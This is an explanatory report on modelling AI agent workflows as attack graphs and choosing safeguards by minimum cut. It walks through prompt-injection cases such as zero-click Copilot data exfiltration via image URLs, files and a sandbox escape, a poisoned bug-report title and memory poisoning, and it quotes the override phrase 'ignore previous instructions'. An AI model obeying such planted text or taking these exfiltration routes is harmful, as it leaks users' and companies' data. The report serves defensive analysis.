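# Attack graphs and minimal cut sets for choosing where to defend AI agent workflows

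## The problem: many routes through an agent workflow and few controls

An attack graph maps the steps an attacker can take from a point they can reach to a point where they can do damage. A minimum cut is the smallest or cheapest set of connections whose removal blocks every such route. Both ideas are older than language models. Attack graphs come from network security, and minimum cuts come from the mathematics of flows. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries out the decision. They hope to help organisations that run agents choose which safeguards to add first, since these organisations could add them in many places but can afford, or put up with, only a few.

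### Agent workflows and prompt injection

A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. Many systems now in use act without that decision. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, describes production systems that read live data, call outside tools, write to databases and, in a growing number of cases, act with no human in between. An agent workflow consists of one or more language-model agents doing a task, along with the tools, memory and messages that connect them. If there are several agents, one typically splits up the user's request and hands the pieces to specialists. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the example of a flight agent and a hotel agent, each with its own tools or databases.

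Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email it has opened as one sequence of text. Developers label these parts and train models to give the labels weight, so *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that nothing in the sequence marks any part as the developer's instructions. But models learn to use the labels from examples, and well-chosen text can override what they learned.

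The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that the analogy has made people underestimate the problem. SQL injection mostly harms a database, while a hijacked agent can do anything its permissions and tools allow. Programmers can also reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data separately, but nobody has an equivalent fix for language models.

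In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the model by typing something like "ignore previous instructions" into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, which appeared in 2023, an attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email, and the victim is a user whose agent retrieves it. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose agent reads it. The victim may be unable to see the text, because it can match the background colour or consist of characters that the model receives but the screen does not display. Indirect injection is the kind that matters for workflows, because they are used largely to read material their users have not read.

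### Why the harm takes several steps

Hostile text in a model's input causes harm only if the model acts on it, something valuable is within reach, and some action carries the damage into the outside world. These abilities are often spread across different parts of a workflow, so the attack has to pass from one part to another. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a method for auditing agents, observes the same pattern in more conventional flaws, where an attacker can often reach a dangerous operation, such as running code on another machine, only after the agent has worked through several steps of a task. In a simple example from RK, one model summarises a document from outside and hands the summary to a second agent that can change a production system. Summarising the document and reading the summary are each harmless alone, but together they let whoever wrote the document influence the system.

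Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages: entering the model's input, jailbreaking (getting the model to drop its trained refusals), exploring what the application can reach, persisting in its memory, taking further orders from the attacker, spreading to other applications or users, and carrying out the theft or payment. They note that attackers skip and merge stages. Of the thirty-six studies and incidents they reviewed, at least twenty-one went through four or more stages according to the paper's abstract, and at least fifteen according to its introduction. These are prominent cases, so neither number is good evidence of how common long attacks are in general, but even the lower one is enough to show that long attacks on commercial products work.

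The newest example is ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Cato AI Labs, a network security company's research group, published it on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls the attacks zero-click, meaning the victim does not have to open or click on anything.

All three begin with one email that contains hidden instructions. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, sets out what happens next. The email sits unread until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot pulls the email into its context along with other material and follows the instructions in it, and it can look up anything the employee has permission to see. The confidential data then has three possible exits:

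- **An image.** Copilot writes the data into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser loads the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetches that address and so passes the data to the attacker's server.
- **A saved file.** Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link loaded with the data, and Microsoft's background processing follows the link. In tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody had opened the file, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report.
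- **Code.** Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that should have no network access. The researchers got around the restriction and sent the data straight out. Antipov notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees no traffic into or out of such sandboxes.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code exit on 17 September, the file exit on 11 November and the image exit on 15 November. Going by those dates, two exits still worked for the same unread email for nearly eight weeks after the first fix.

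Cato knows of no customer who lost data this way, so ReLeak shows only what attackers could have done. An attack on the coding tool Cline had real victims. Cline's developers had set up an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can file one. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a researcher disclosed a flaw in this setup on 9 February 2026, and eight days later an unknown actor used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. For eight hours, every developer who updated the tool also got a second AI agent they had not asked for. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The attacker got in through the title of a bug report. Simon Willison points out that the sorting bot had no access to the passwords for publishing new releases, which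 ought to have limited the damage. The attacker reached them through a cache, a store of reusable files that the bot's job shared with other jobs.

### Sources, sinks, links and controls

Such cases can be described using the same four terms. A **source** is a point where an attacker's text can enter the workflow, such as an incoming email or a web page. A **sink** is an action that can cause the harm, such as sending data outside or making a payment. A **link** is a channel that carries text or data from one part of the workflow to the next, and a **route** is a chain of links from a source to a sink. ReLeak had one source, the inbox, and three sinks.

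*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between the delivery of the hostile text and the channel that returns data to the attacker. Some attacks, though, have a sink that doesn't leak data. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The source there is a web page and the sink is a payment, so no data has to return to the attacker.

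A **control** is a safeguard on one or more links, such as a permission rule, an allow-list (a list of the only addresses or recipients the software accepts), a filter that looks for hostile text, or a person who approves an action before it happens. RK recommends several controls: permissions no wider than the task requires, testing in a sandbox before an agent gets real access, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. Its checklist also includes detailed logs of what an agent read and did, which are valuable after an incident but don't close any links.

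Workflows have few controls because each one slows or blocks legitimate work. Approval takes up staff time, and people who approve a hundred requests a day stop reading them. An allow-list blocks legitimate tasks that involve new addresses, and a filter strict enough to catch most attacks will also hold back ordinary mail. According to RK, many teams under pressure grant far more access than a task needs because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working.

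### An office assistant with nine links

The example in this report is an invented office assistant, much smaller than Copilot, with three agents. The Reader reads incoming email, the Researcher searches the web, and the Planner decides what to do and sends messages. A shared memory holds the agents' notes and the company's customer records. Nine links connect these parts to each other and to the outside.

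| Link | From | To | What passes along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email (source) | Reader | Incoming messages |
| 2 | Web (source) | Researcher | Pages and search results |
| 3 | Reader | Planner | Summaries and requests |
| 4 | Reader | Memory | Notes for later |
| 5 | Memory | Planner | Notes and customer records |
| 6 | Memory | Researcher | Notes and customer records |
| 7 | Researcher | Planner | Findings |
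| 8 | Planner | Outside (sink) | Messages to any recipient |
| 9 | Researcher | Outside (sink) | Requests for web addresses |

Fetching a page (link 9) can also send data out, because a web address can contain any text and whoever runs the server sees the whole address. If the Researcher requests a page on an attacker's site with a customer's name and phone number added to the end of the address, the attacker receives both. The image exit in ReLeak relied on the same trick.

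Suppose an attacker wants the customer records and emails the company. One route uses links 1, 3 and 8. The email claims to come from an auditor and asks for the current customer list. The Reader summarises it (link 1) and passes the request on as a task (link 3). The task looks like any other from the Reader, so the Planner looks up the records in memory and sends them to the "auditor" (link 8).

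A slower route uses links 1, 4, 6 and 9. This time the email contains what looks like a standing instruction to check every customer's details at a certain web address before researching them. The Reader saves it as a note (link 4). Days later an employee asks for background on a client. The Researcher reads the note together with the client's record (link 6) and requests the address with the client's details in it (link 9). The details leave without anyone sending a message, and the original email may no longer exist by then. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported a real attack through memory in August 2026, in which attackers used a chain of flaws called CoSnitch to plant lasting entries in the assistant's memory. Microsoft has since patched the flaws.

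The two routes share only link 1. Human approval on link 8 would probably stop the first route but would not affect the second. A good enough filter on link 1 would stop both, but a hostile web page comes in through link 2 and can direct the Researcher to an outside address without involving the email. Even this small assistant has six routes from a source to a sink. Someone can still find them all by hand when there are only nine links, but companies' real workflows are larger.

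### The argument for defending at the cut

The case for letting a cut decide where the controls go rests on four premises:

- (a) The graph contains every route that matters.
- (b) A control on a link really closes it.
- (c) The defender knows the costs of controls well enough to rank sets of them.
- (d) Closing every route is the right aim, as against lowering the expected loss.

If all four hold, the smallest or cheapest cut shows where to defend first.

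Recent work already builds on this reasoning. *Airlock* (2026) computes a minimum-cost cut to decide which activity to shut off once an attacker has compromised some of the agents in a system, and *PACE* (2026) applies the same mathematics to an agent's individual tool calls. If the reasoning holds, it reduces a long list of concerns to a short list of tasks and, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes, keeps defenders from mistaking a control that blocks one route for a complete defence. However, a cut is optimal only for the graph, costs and aim that someone supplied, and *PACE* acknowledges that an optimal cut is not necessarily useful.

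ReLeak casts doubt on the first two premises. Anyone drawing Copilot's graph from Microsoft's documentation would have left out the link from the code sandbox to the internet, because the documentation ruled it out. They could easily have missed the background processing of saved files too, since most people wouldn't think of it as part of the assistant. As for (b), Microsoft had protections against injected instructions between the inbox and the model, but according to Cato they didn't block any of the three attacks.

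Premise (c) is harder to test on a single incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through a scenario in which a hidden compromise spreads across a fleet of agents and ends in mass deletion. One way to contain the spread takes two measures and another takes three. The first set is smaller, but it requires isolating the channel that carries the attacker's trigger and stopping agents from passing the compromise to one another, which in some organisations could well be more expensive than the three measures. The paper warns that "Not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable."

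Premise (d) depends on what the defender is trying to achieve. On 17 September, Microsoft had closed one of the three exits. If the aim is to leave no route open, that fix had achieved nothing yet. For a defender trying to reduce expected loss (the chance of each harm multiplied by its size), it may have achieved a good deal if most attackers would have used the code sandbox, but almost nothing if they could switch to another exit by rewriting a line of the email.

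## Attack graphs and how an agent workflow is written as one

Premise (a), that the graph contains every route that matters, depends on how the graph is built. The nodes and arrows of an attack graph can stand for goals and sub-goals, for snapshots of a whole system, or for single conditions such as "the attacker can run programs on this machine". This choice largely determines whether software can build the graph for a system of realistic size.

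### Attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top, splits it into ways of reaching it, and splits those again (Schneier, 1999, *Attack Trees*). In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so an OR node joins them. To overhear the combination, the attacker must listen in and the owner must say it aloud, so an AND node joins those two conditions.

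The analyst gives each step at the bottom a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node the sum of its branches. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker could switch to threats. An attacker could likewise switch between Copilot's three exits.

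Schneier builds the tree by thinking of every attack he can, handing the tree to someone else, and repeating, possibly for months. He admits you may still miss an attack. Trees also handle shared steps badly. Link 1 of the office assistant lies on four of its six routes, so a tree that spelled out every route would show it four times, and someone counting steps to block could count it four times.

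### Graphs of whole-system states

In a state graph, each node is a snapshot of the entire system, including which machines the attacker controls, which services are running, and which machines trust each other. An arrow is an action that turns one snapshot into another. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) presented an early tool of this kind, which looked for the routes most likely to succeed or requiring the least effort.

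Oleg Sheyner and colleagues formally defined attack graphs in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) include in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. An attack graph is a tuple (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, τ lists which state can follow which, S₀ contains the starting states, and Sₛ contains the states in which the attacker has succeeded. An attack is a sequence of states that starts in S₀, uses only transitions in τ, and ends in Sₛ.

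Sheyner's group built these graphs with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and searches for one that breaks a stated requirement. Model checkers normally report a single violation, but the group changed theirs to keep all of them. They proved that the resulting graph contains every attack possible in the model and no state irrelevant to an attack. This guarantee covers only the model, so the graph cannot include an action that nobody described to the program.

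Their test network had two target computers behind a firewall and four kinds of attack. Describing it took 91 yes-or-no variables, which allows 2⁹¹ states, but only 101 could occur, and the tool finished in about five seconds. The group then added two computers, four more attacks and several new vulnerabilities. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows and took two hours to build. Model checking took only five minutes of that, so better code would have saved a lot of time, but it would not have made the graph smaller.

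The graph is large because it records every combination of completed steps. Suppose an attacker can take ten independent steps. Each step is either done or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, with 5,120 arrows between them. The attacker can take the steps in more than 3.6 million orders, each a separate route through the graph, although a defender would treat them all as the same attack. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that Sheyner's tool produced a graph with ten million arrows for a network of ten computers with five vulnerabilities each. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that no system had yet analysed a network of more than twenty computers.

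### Graphs of conditions, and what monotonicity buys

A condition graph has one node for each fact about the system or the attacker. Arrows lead from the conditions an exploit needs to the conditions it creates. The ten independent steps now add ten results to the graph instead of 1,024 snapshots. Researchers call these graphs exploit dependency graphs, or logical attack graphs if software derives them by logic. Ou and colleagues say that a graph of snapshots shows how an attack can happen, while a condition graph shows why it can.

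The saving depends on an assumption called monotonicity, which Paul Ammann and colleagues proposed in 2002. It means that an attacker never loses what an earlier step gained. Software then has to record each gain only once and can ignore the order of the steps. Ou and colleagues proved in 2006 that a logical attack graph for N machines has a size of at most O(N²), so doubling the network roughly quadruples the graph in the worst case. They generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

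*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that methods based on this assumption cannot represent real situations, such as an exploit that crashes the service the attacker needs for the next step. Ou and colleagues reply that most attacks, including those in which the attacker loses something along the way, have their root causes in how the system is configured, and that the graph can include those causes without the details of the attack.

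An attacker can lose progress in an agent workflow in many ways. A conversation ends and the planted instruction disappears with it, a summary leaves the instruction out, or an employee notices something odd and deletes the email. A monotone graph ignores these losses, but for choosing defences the error is mostly on the safe side. If an attack works when the attacker can lose things, the same steps also work when the attacker keeps everything, so the graph includes every real route along with some that would fail in practice. Controls that close all of its routes therefore close the real ones too, as long as the underlying facts are right, though the defender may use more controls than necessary.

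A monotone graph is also badly suited to answering some questions. Sheyner's group asked which attacks reach the goal without setting off an alarm. "No alarm so far" is a condition that later steps can make false, and the attacker cannot undo an alarm.

### How MulVAL derives a graph from facts and rules

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, presented the tool on which much of the later work builds. Its user describes a network as a list of facts in Datalog, a simple logic language. The fact `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)`, for instance, means that machines on the internet can connect to the web server on the port used for web pages. Scanning software supplies many of the facts, including which known vulnerabilities each machine has. Experts write the rules, which describe how an attacker can turn some conditions into others. One of them is:

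```
netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(P, H1, Priv),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

The conclusion comes before the `:-` and the conditions come after it. The rule means that if someone (P) can run programs on one machine (H1), and the network lets that machine connect to another (H2), then P can connect to H2.

MulVAL applies its rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until there are no new conclusions. In one simulated attack, the attacker uses a flaw in the web server to run programs there. By the rule above, the attacker can now connect to the file server, which the firewall hides from the internet, and uses a flaw in that server to take control of it. The file server stores programs that the staff's workstation runs. The attacker replaces one with a malicious version, waits for someone to start it, and gets the project plans on the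 workstation.

The 2006 version records each use of a rule and builds a graph from the record. Each use of a rule becomes an AND node, because all of its conditions must hold. Each derived condition becomes an OR node, because any one rule that produces it is enough. The graph resembles Schneier's tree, but software builds it, and a condition used in several attacks appears only once, with several arrows.

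The original tool took 15.8 seconds to analyse a simulated network of 2,000 machines, not counting the scans. Ou and colleagues also ran it on three real machines on a network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstation. Only one let an outsider in, since the other three required a login and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. Using this analysis, the administrators patched that one first and put off the other three, because patching them would have meant restarting machines that people were using.

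MulVAL can also test for flaws that nobody has found yet. It adds a hypothetical bug to each program in turn and checks whether an attacker could then reach something forbidden. With 1,000 machines and twenty kinds of program, testing one hypothetical bug at a time took 12 seconds in total, and testing all pairs took 273 seconds. This partly answers Schneier's worry about forgotten attacks, but only for unknown flaws that fit a known pattern.

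MulVAL had 24 rules in 2005, and they described general methods of attack. The details of individual bugs were in the facts, so a new bug seldom required a new rule. New kinds of system do require new rules, and researchers are still writing them. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) extends MulVAL to attacks that arrive through the software a company obtains from others. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) points out that tools like MulVAL work out what an attacker can reach once the facts and rules exist, but don't address where the rules come from.

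### ATAG: MulVAL's method applied to agents

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, wrote such facts and rules for agent workflows. They published the work in June 2025. Their facts describe the agents, the channels between them, the models they run on, and the safeguards they lack:

| Fact | What it states |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent` | This agent takes the user's request |
| `outputAgent` | This agent delivers the final answer or action |
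| `execCode` | This agent can use this tool |
| `hacl` | One agent passes data directly to another |
| `dataFlow` | Two agents exchange data indirectly, through shared resources |
| `externalInteraction` | This agent exchanges data with the internet |
| `llmEngine` | This agent runs on this language model |
| `vulExists` | This model is vulnerable to this known attack |
| `missingGuardrail` | This agent lacks this safeguard |

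Some names come from MulVAL but have a different meaning. In MulVAL, `execCode` means an attacker can run programs on a machine, which is far worse than an agent having a tool.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote one set of rules for an attack that spreads misinformation and another for an attack that leaks data. The misinformation set has three rules, which pass the attack from agent to agent:

- An agent is open to prompt injection if it takes the user's request, its model has a recorded weakness to malicious links, and it has no filter on its input.
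- An agent is open to "excessive agency" (doing more than its job requires) if it receives data from an agent that is open to prompt injection, its own model has a matching weakness, and it can reach the internet.
- The agent that delivers the answer is open to misinformation if it receives data from an agent with excessive agency and its model has a recorded weakness to planted content.

They applied these rules to a trip planner with three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The first agent extracts the destination from the user's request, the second researches it on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. An attacker adds a sentence to a request for a cultural trip to Palermo, telling the planner to favour a certain travel blog. The research agent visits the blog, where hidden text praises a "restaurant" the attacker has chosen, and the third agent adds it to the itinerary.

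The resulting graph is a single chain of three rule applications that depend on twelve facts. Removing any one of these facts makes the attack impossible. One of them is that the first agent has no input filter, so in ATAG a filter there always stops the attack, which builds premise (b) into the rules.

The other application answers email. An orchestrator hands work to four agents, which fetch messages, categorise them, rank them by urgency, and draft and send replies. In the first email, the attacker threatens the categoriser with termination and orders it to include its own instructions in its output. The drafter sends those instructions back to the attacker in a reply. In a later email, written to look urgent, the attacker requests a search for recent messages with words like "Confidential" in the subject. The drafter runs the search and replies with the subject, sender and first fifty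 characters of each message.

Here the rules follow one particular attack so closely that they turn its incidental steps into requirements. As printed, the rule for data leakage requires that the drafter has already leaked the system's instructions. But nothing in the later email obviously depends on the stolen instructions, and an attacker who guessed how the system worked could send it without stealing them first. If a defender cut the graph at that step by protecting the instructions, the graph would show the mailbox as protected when it was still open to attack.

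Hand-written facts can also be incomplete. The facts printed for the email responder give no model for the categoriser, and without that line the rules cannot derive either leak. The working files presumably include it, since the paper's graph shows both leaks. If a company forgot a line like this when writing its own facts, its graph would omit the leaks and the workflow would look secure.

#### The vulnerability database

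The `vulExists` facts come from a database that the authors compiled because no standard catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities existed. Each record lists an attack, the model version it works on, the kind of tool involved, the attack's severity and, where known, its success rate. For example, one record lists a 64% success rate against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for Phantom, an attack that plants a poisoned document in the material a model searches. At publication, the database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the authors' own attacks.

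This is barely more than one record per version. Every ATAG rule requires a `vulExists` fact, so if a company moved its agents to a model with no records, ATAG would draw no attacks, even if the new model were easier to fool. MulVAL's what-if method suggests that a better default is to assume that attackers can inject any model and to use the database only for success rates.

#### How ATAG scores agents and paths

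An agent's score is its number of interactions with other agents multiplied by an attack success rate from the database. The number of interactions is meant to approximate how much damage a hijacked agent could do.

Applied to the office assistant, this ranks the Researcher last if all three agents have the same success rate. The Reader has three interactions: one with the Planner directly, and one each with the Planner and the Researcher through memory. The Planner also has three, and the Researcher has two. This ranking is odd because the Researcher is the only agent with both a source and a sink of its own. One hostile web page could make it look up the customer records and send them out without involving any other agent. ATAG's total excludes connections to the internet, which matter most for this purpose.

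ATAG scores paths much as Schneier's tree calculates costs, but with different arithmetic. It multiplies the scores of a step's conditions by the rule's own score, and where several rules lead to the same result, it takes the highest score. Leaving aside the rules' own scores, a path of three steps with success rates of 80%, 50% and 50% scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. This is a probability only if each rate still holds after the earlier steps have succeeded. ATAG then sorts the paths from riskiest to least risky.

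Gandhi and colleagues give no scores for either application. They could not have taken every attack's success rate from the database, because its record of the system-prompt theft in the email responder doesn't include one.

ATAG does not compute a cut either. A ranking of paths shows which attack to worry about most, but the best place for a control depends on which links the paths share. A defender working down a ranked list might block link 3 of the office assistant to stop one attack and link 4 to stop the next, when a single control on link 1 would stop both.

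#### What the case studies establish

The authors conclude that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated, which is expected because they wrote the rules for those attacks. The case studies establish that MulVAL's language can express attacks on agents, but they give no evidence that ATAG would find an attack its authors had not thought of. A better test would be to fix the rules, give them to someone with a different workflow, and see which working attacks the graph missed. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 kinds of attack specific to systems with several agents, which would be a reasonable place to start.

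Gandhi and colleagues leave larger systems and automatic mitigation to future work. Size could become a problem sooner than MulVAL's speed suggests, because ATAG's scoring lists every path, and even a compact graph can contain exponentially many. Ou and colleagues ran into this problem on a real network of only twenty machines, with an earlier version of MulVAL that listed paths. ATAG's procedure, as printed, also doesn't check for loops. Its own rules never produce them, but a more general rule easily could when two agents send each other messages.

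### Later graphs of agent workflows

Several groups have since drawn agents as graphs, most of them without MulVAL. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) uses a chain of five nodes: input, configuration, execution, output and final response. Every chained attack passes through all five, so blocking any one of the four arrows between them stops every such attack. The graph is therefore too coarse to help choose where to defend.

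*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents that use tools, draws a graph much closer to the office assistant's sources, sinks and links. An example path runs from a web page the attacker controls, through the model's output, to a changed system file, and defences are marked on the arrows they block. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) uses the same seven layers for all systems, and the analyst fills in the nodes and paths for each system. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) looks for add-ons that are harmless individually but dangerous together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* goes beyond ATAG by working out the cuts for its scenario, though by hand.

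Most of these graphs depend on what an analyst thought to include. *AgentLens* reduces that dependence by building its graph from the agent's own code. The nodes are functions, tools and memory modules, with an arrow wherever one calls another or passes data to it. *AgentLens* then adds the agent's existing safeguards, known weaknesses from public databases, and suspected weaknesses that an AI coding agent finds in the code. It uses the graph to list paths from entry points to dangerous operations, writes an attack for each path, and runs the attack on the real agent with its safeguards on.

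AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent to test five popular open-source coding agents. It listed 70 paths, an average of 14 per agent, and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. The gap suggests that many paths in such a graph can't be exploited in practice, although a failed test doesn't prove a path safe, since a better attack might work. Testing the paths also addresses the main weakness of ATAG's evaluation, because the AgentLens results did not depend on attacks the authors had already carried out.

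Writing the rules still seems to be hard. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) keeps MulVAL as its reasoning engine and cites ATAG as one of MulVAL's extensions. It describes adapting the facts and rules to a new field as substantial engineering work.

### The office assistant in two facts and a rule

For a workflow as small as the office assistant, the encoding can be very simple:

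```
reached(reader).
openLink(reader, planner).

reached(B) :- reached(A), openLink(A, B).
```

The facts are that the attacker's text has reached the Reader and that a link runs from the Reader to the Planner with no control closing it (link 3). The rule is that if the attacker's text has reached A, and an open link runs from A to B, then the attacker's text has reached B. The text has therefore reached the Planner. With one `openLink` fact for each of the nine links, and with email and the web as starting points, applying the same rule repeatedly leads to the conclusion that the attacker has reached the outside. Tracing the derivations back gives the six routes.

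This rule is cruder than ATAG in some ways. It assumes that every agent obeys and passes on whatever it receives, which overstates what attackers can do. It also tracks only the attacker's instructions, while stealing customer records requires the records to reach the exit as well. Fault trees are better at expressing that both must happen. But the rule doesn't depend on a particular model or attack, so the graph doesn't become empty when the company changes models, and incidental steps don't become requirements.

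The rule is also convenient for finding cuts because each use of it depends on only one earlier gain by the attacker. The graph therefore consists of plain arrows, and closing a link means deleting one `openLink` fact. ATAG's rule for data leakage requires several earlier gains at once, so it cannot be drawn with plain arrows.

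## The fewest links that separate source from sink

When a graph consists of plain arrows, as the office assistant's does, a computer can almost instantly find the smallest set of links to close. A **cut** is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from any source to any sink. The office assistant's nine links together form a cut, but closing them all would stop the assistant from doing anything. A cut is **minimal** if putting back any one of its links reopens a route. A **minimum cut** has the fewest links of any cut or, when links have weights, the lowest total weight.

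A minimal cut has no unnecessary links, while a minimum cut has the fewest links of any cut. Links 2, 4 and 8 form a minimal cut because closing all three blocks every attack, and reopening any one of them lets an attack through. They are not a minimum cut, because another cut needs only two links.

### Why two links are enough and one is not

Under the simple rule for the office assistant, an attack succeeds whenever text from an email or a web page can reach the outside. The six routes are:

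- from email: 1-3-8, 1-4-5-8, 1-4-6-9 and 1-4-6-7-8
- from the web: 2-9 and 2-7-8

Routes 1-3-8 and 2-9 have no link in common, so closing one link cannot block both. A cut of two links must take one from each route, which leaves six pairs to check. Closing links 1 and 9 leaves 2-7-8 open, closing 2 and 8 leaves 1-4-6-9 open, and closing 3 with either 2 or 9 leaves 1-4-5-8 open. The two pairs that work are {1, 2}, which stops the assistant from reading email and the web, and {8, 9}, which closes both exits.

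### Finding a minimum cut by sending flow

Checking pairs by hand is impractical for a large graph. The standard method comes from the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956. Each link has a capacity equal to the cost of closing it. A flow sends quantities from the sources to the sinks so that no link carries more than its capacity and every part in between passes on exactly what it receives. The theorem is that the largest possible flow equals the cost of a minimum cut.

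Half of this is easy to see, because every unit of flow must cross at least one link of any cut, so those links need enough capacity for the whole flow. No flow can therefore exceed the total capacity of any cut. If a flow equals the total capacity of a cut, the flow is as large as possible and the cut's capacity is as small as possible. Such a flow proves that no cut has a smaller capacity, and a reviewer can check the proof without trusting the software that found it. The flow does not measure how much text an attacker sends.

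An augmenting-path algorithm builds the flow one route at a time:

1. Find a route from a source to a sink on which every link has capacity to spare.
2. Send as much along it as its tightest link allows.
3. Let later routes run backwards along a link that already carries flow, which cancels some of that flow.
4. Repeat until no such route exists. Then mark every part that the sources can still reach through spare capacity or by cancelling flow. The links from marked to unmarked parts are a minimum cut.

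The third step corrects bad early choices. Suppose a source feeds agents A and B, each agent has its own exit, A can also pass text to B, and every link has a capacity of 1. If the first route runs from the source through A and B to B's exit, a second route that starts with B can't go forward because B's exit is already full. It can instead run backwards to A, which cancels the transfer between the agents, and then use A's exit. The result is two separate routes, one through each agent.

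If each link in the office assistant has a capacity of 1, the algorithm might send one unit along links 1, 3 and 8 and another along links 2 and 9. Links 1 and 2 are then full, so the sources can't reach any other node and the algorithm returns {1, 2}. If it searches backwards from the outside instead, it finds links 8 and 9 full and returns {8, 9}. If the algorithm always takes the shortest available route, its running time grows at worst in proportion to the number of nodes times the square of the number of links.

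### Costs choose between cuts of the same size

Both two-link cuts stop every attack in the graph, but the company would lose much more usefulness with one than with the other. The numbers below are invented and represent the usefulness lost by closing each link.

| Link | Cost | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email to Reader | 10 | The assistant no longer reads incoming email |
| 2. Web to Researcher | 6 | No web research |
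| 3. Reader to Planner | 8 | Requests in emails no longer become tasks |
| 4. Reader to Memory | 2 | No notes from email |
| 5. Memory to Planner | 2 | Staff look up notes and records for the Planner |
| 6. Memory to Researcher | 1 | Research without customer background |
| 7. Researcher to Planner | 3 | Staff pass on the findings |
| 8. Planner to Outside | 4 | Staff write and send outgoing messages |
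| 9. Researcher to Outside | 1 | The Researcher sees only copies of pages that a search service holds |

Closing the exits costs 4 + 1 = 5, while closing the entrances costs 10 + 6 = 16. A flow of 4 along route 1-3-8 and 1 along route 2-9 adds up to 5, so no cut can be cheaper. The assistant has nine cuts with no spare member:

| Cut | Number of links | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {8, 9} | 2 | 5 |
| {2, 6, 8} | 3 | 11 |
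| {2, 4, 8} | 3 | 12 |
| {1, 7, 9} | 3 | 14 |
| {3, 4, 7, 9} | 4 | 14 |
| {3, 5, 7, 9} | 4 | 14 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 16 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 3 | 16 |
| {2, 3, 5, 6} | 4 | 17 |

Counting links is a poor guide to cost here. The cut {1, 2} ties for the fewest links, at two, but five cuts with three or four links cost less. A tool that only counted links could return either two-link cut, and the company might give up reading email when it could have closed the exits for less than a third of the cost. Airlock therefore looks for a minimum-cost cut.

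Nobody can measure lost usefulness precisely, but the best cut often stays the same despite large errors. The loss for link 8 could triple, or that for link 9 could rise sixfold, and {8, 9} would still have the smallest total loss. If the loss for link 8 exceeded 13, three other cuts would tie for the smallest total, at 14. Rerunning the calculation with pessimistic estimates is an easy way to find out whether premise (c), that the defender knows the losses well enough, matters for a particular workflow.

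A defender can also give a link an infinite cost, so that the algorithm avoids cutting it whenever it can. But if the assistant's job is to answer email from strangers, the job itself follows a route like 1-3-8, and any cut stops it. A company in this position needs a control that lets ordinary replies through and stops harmful ones. It then relies on premise (b), that the control closes the link to attackers.

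### Cutting agents, joining sources and handling ties

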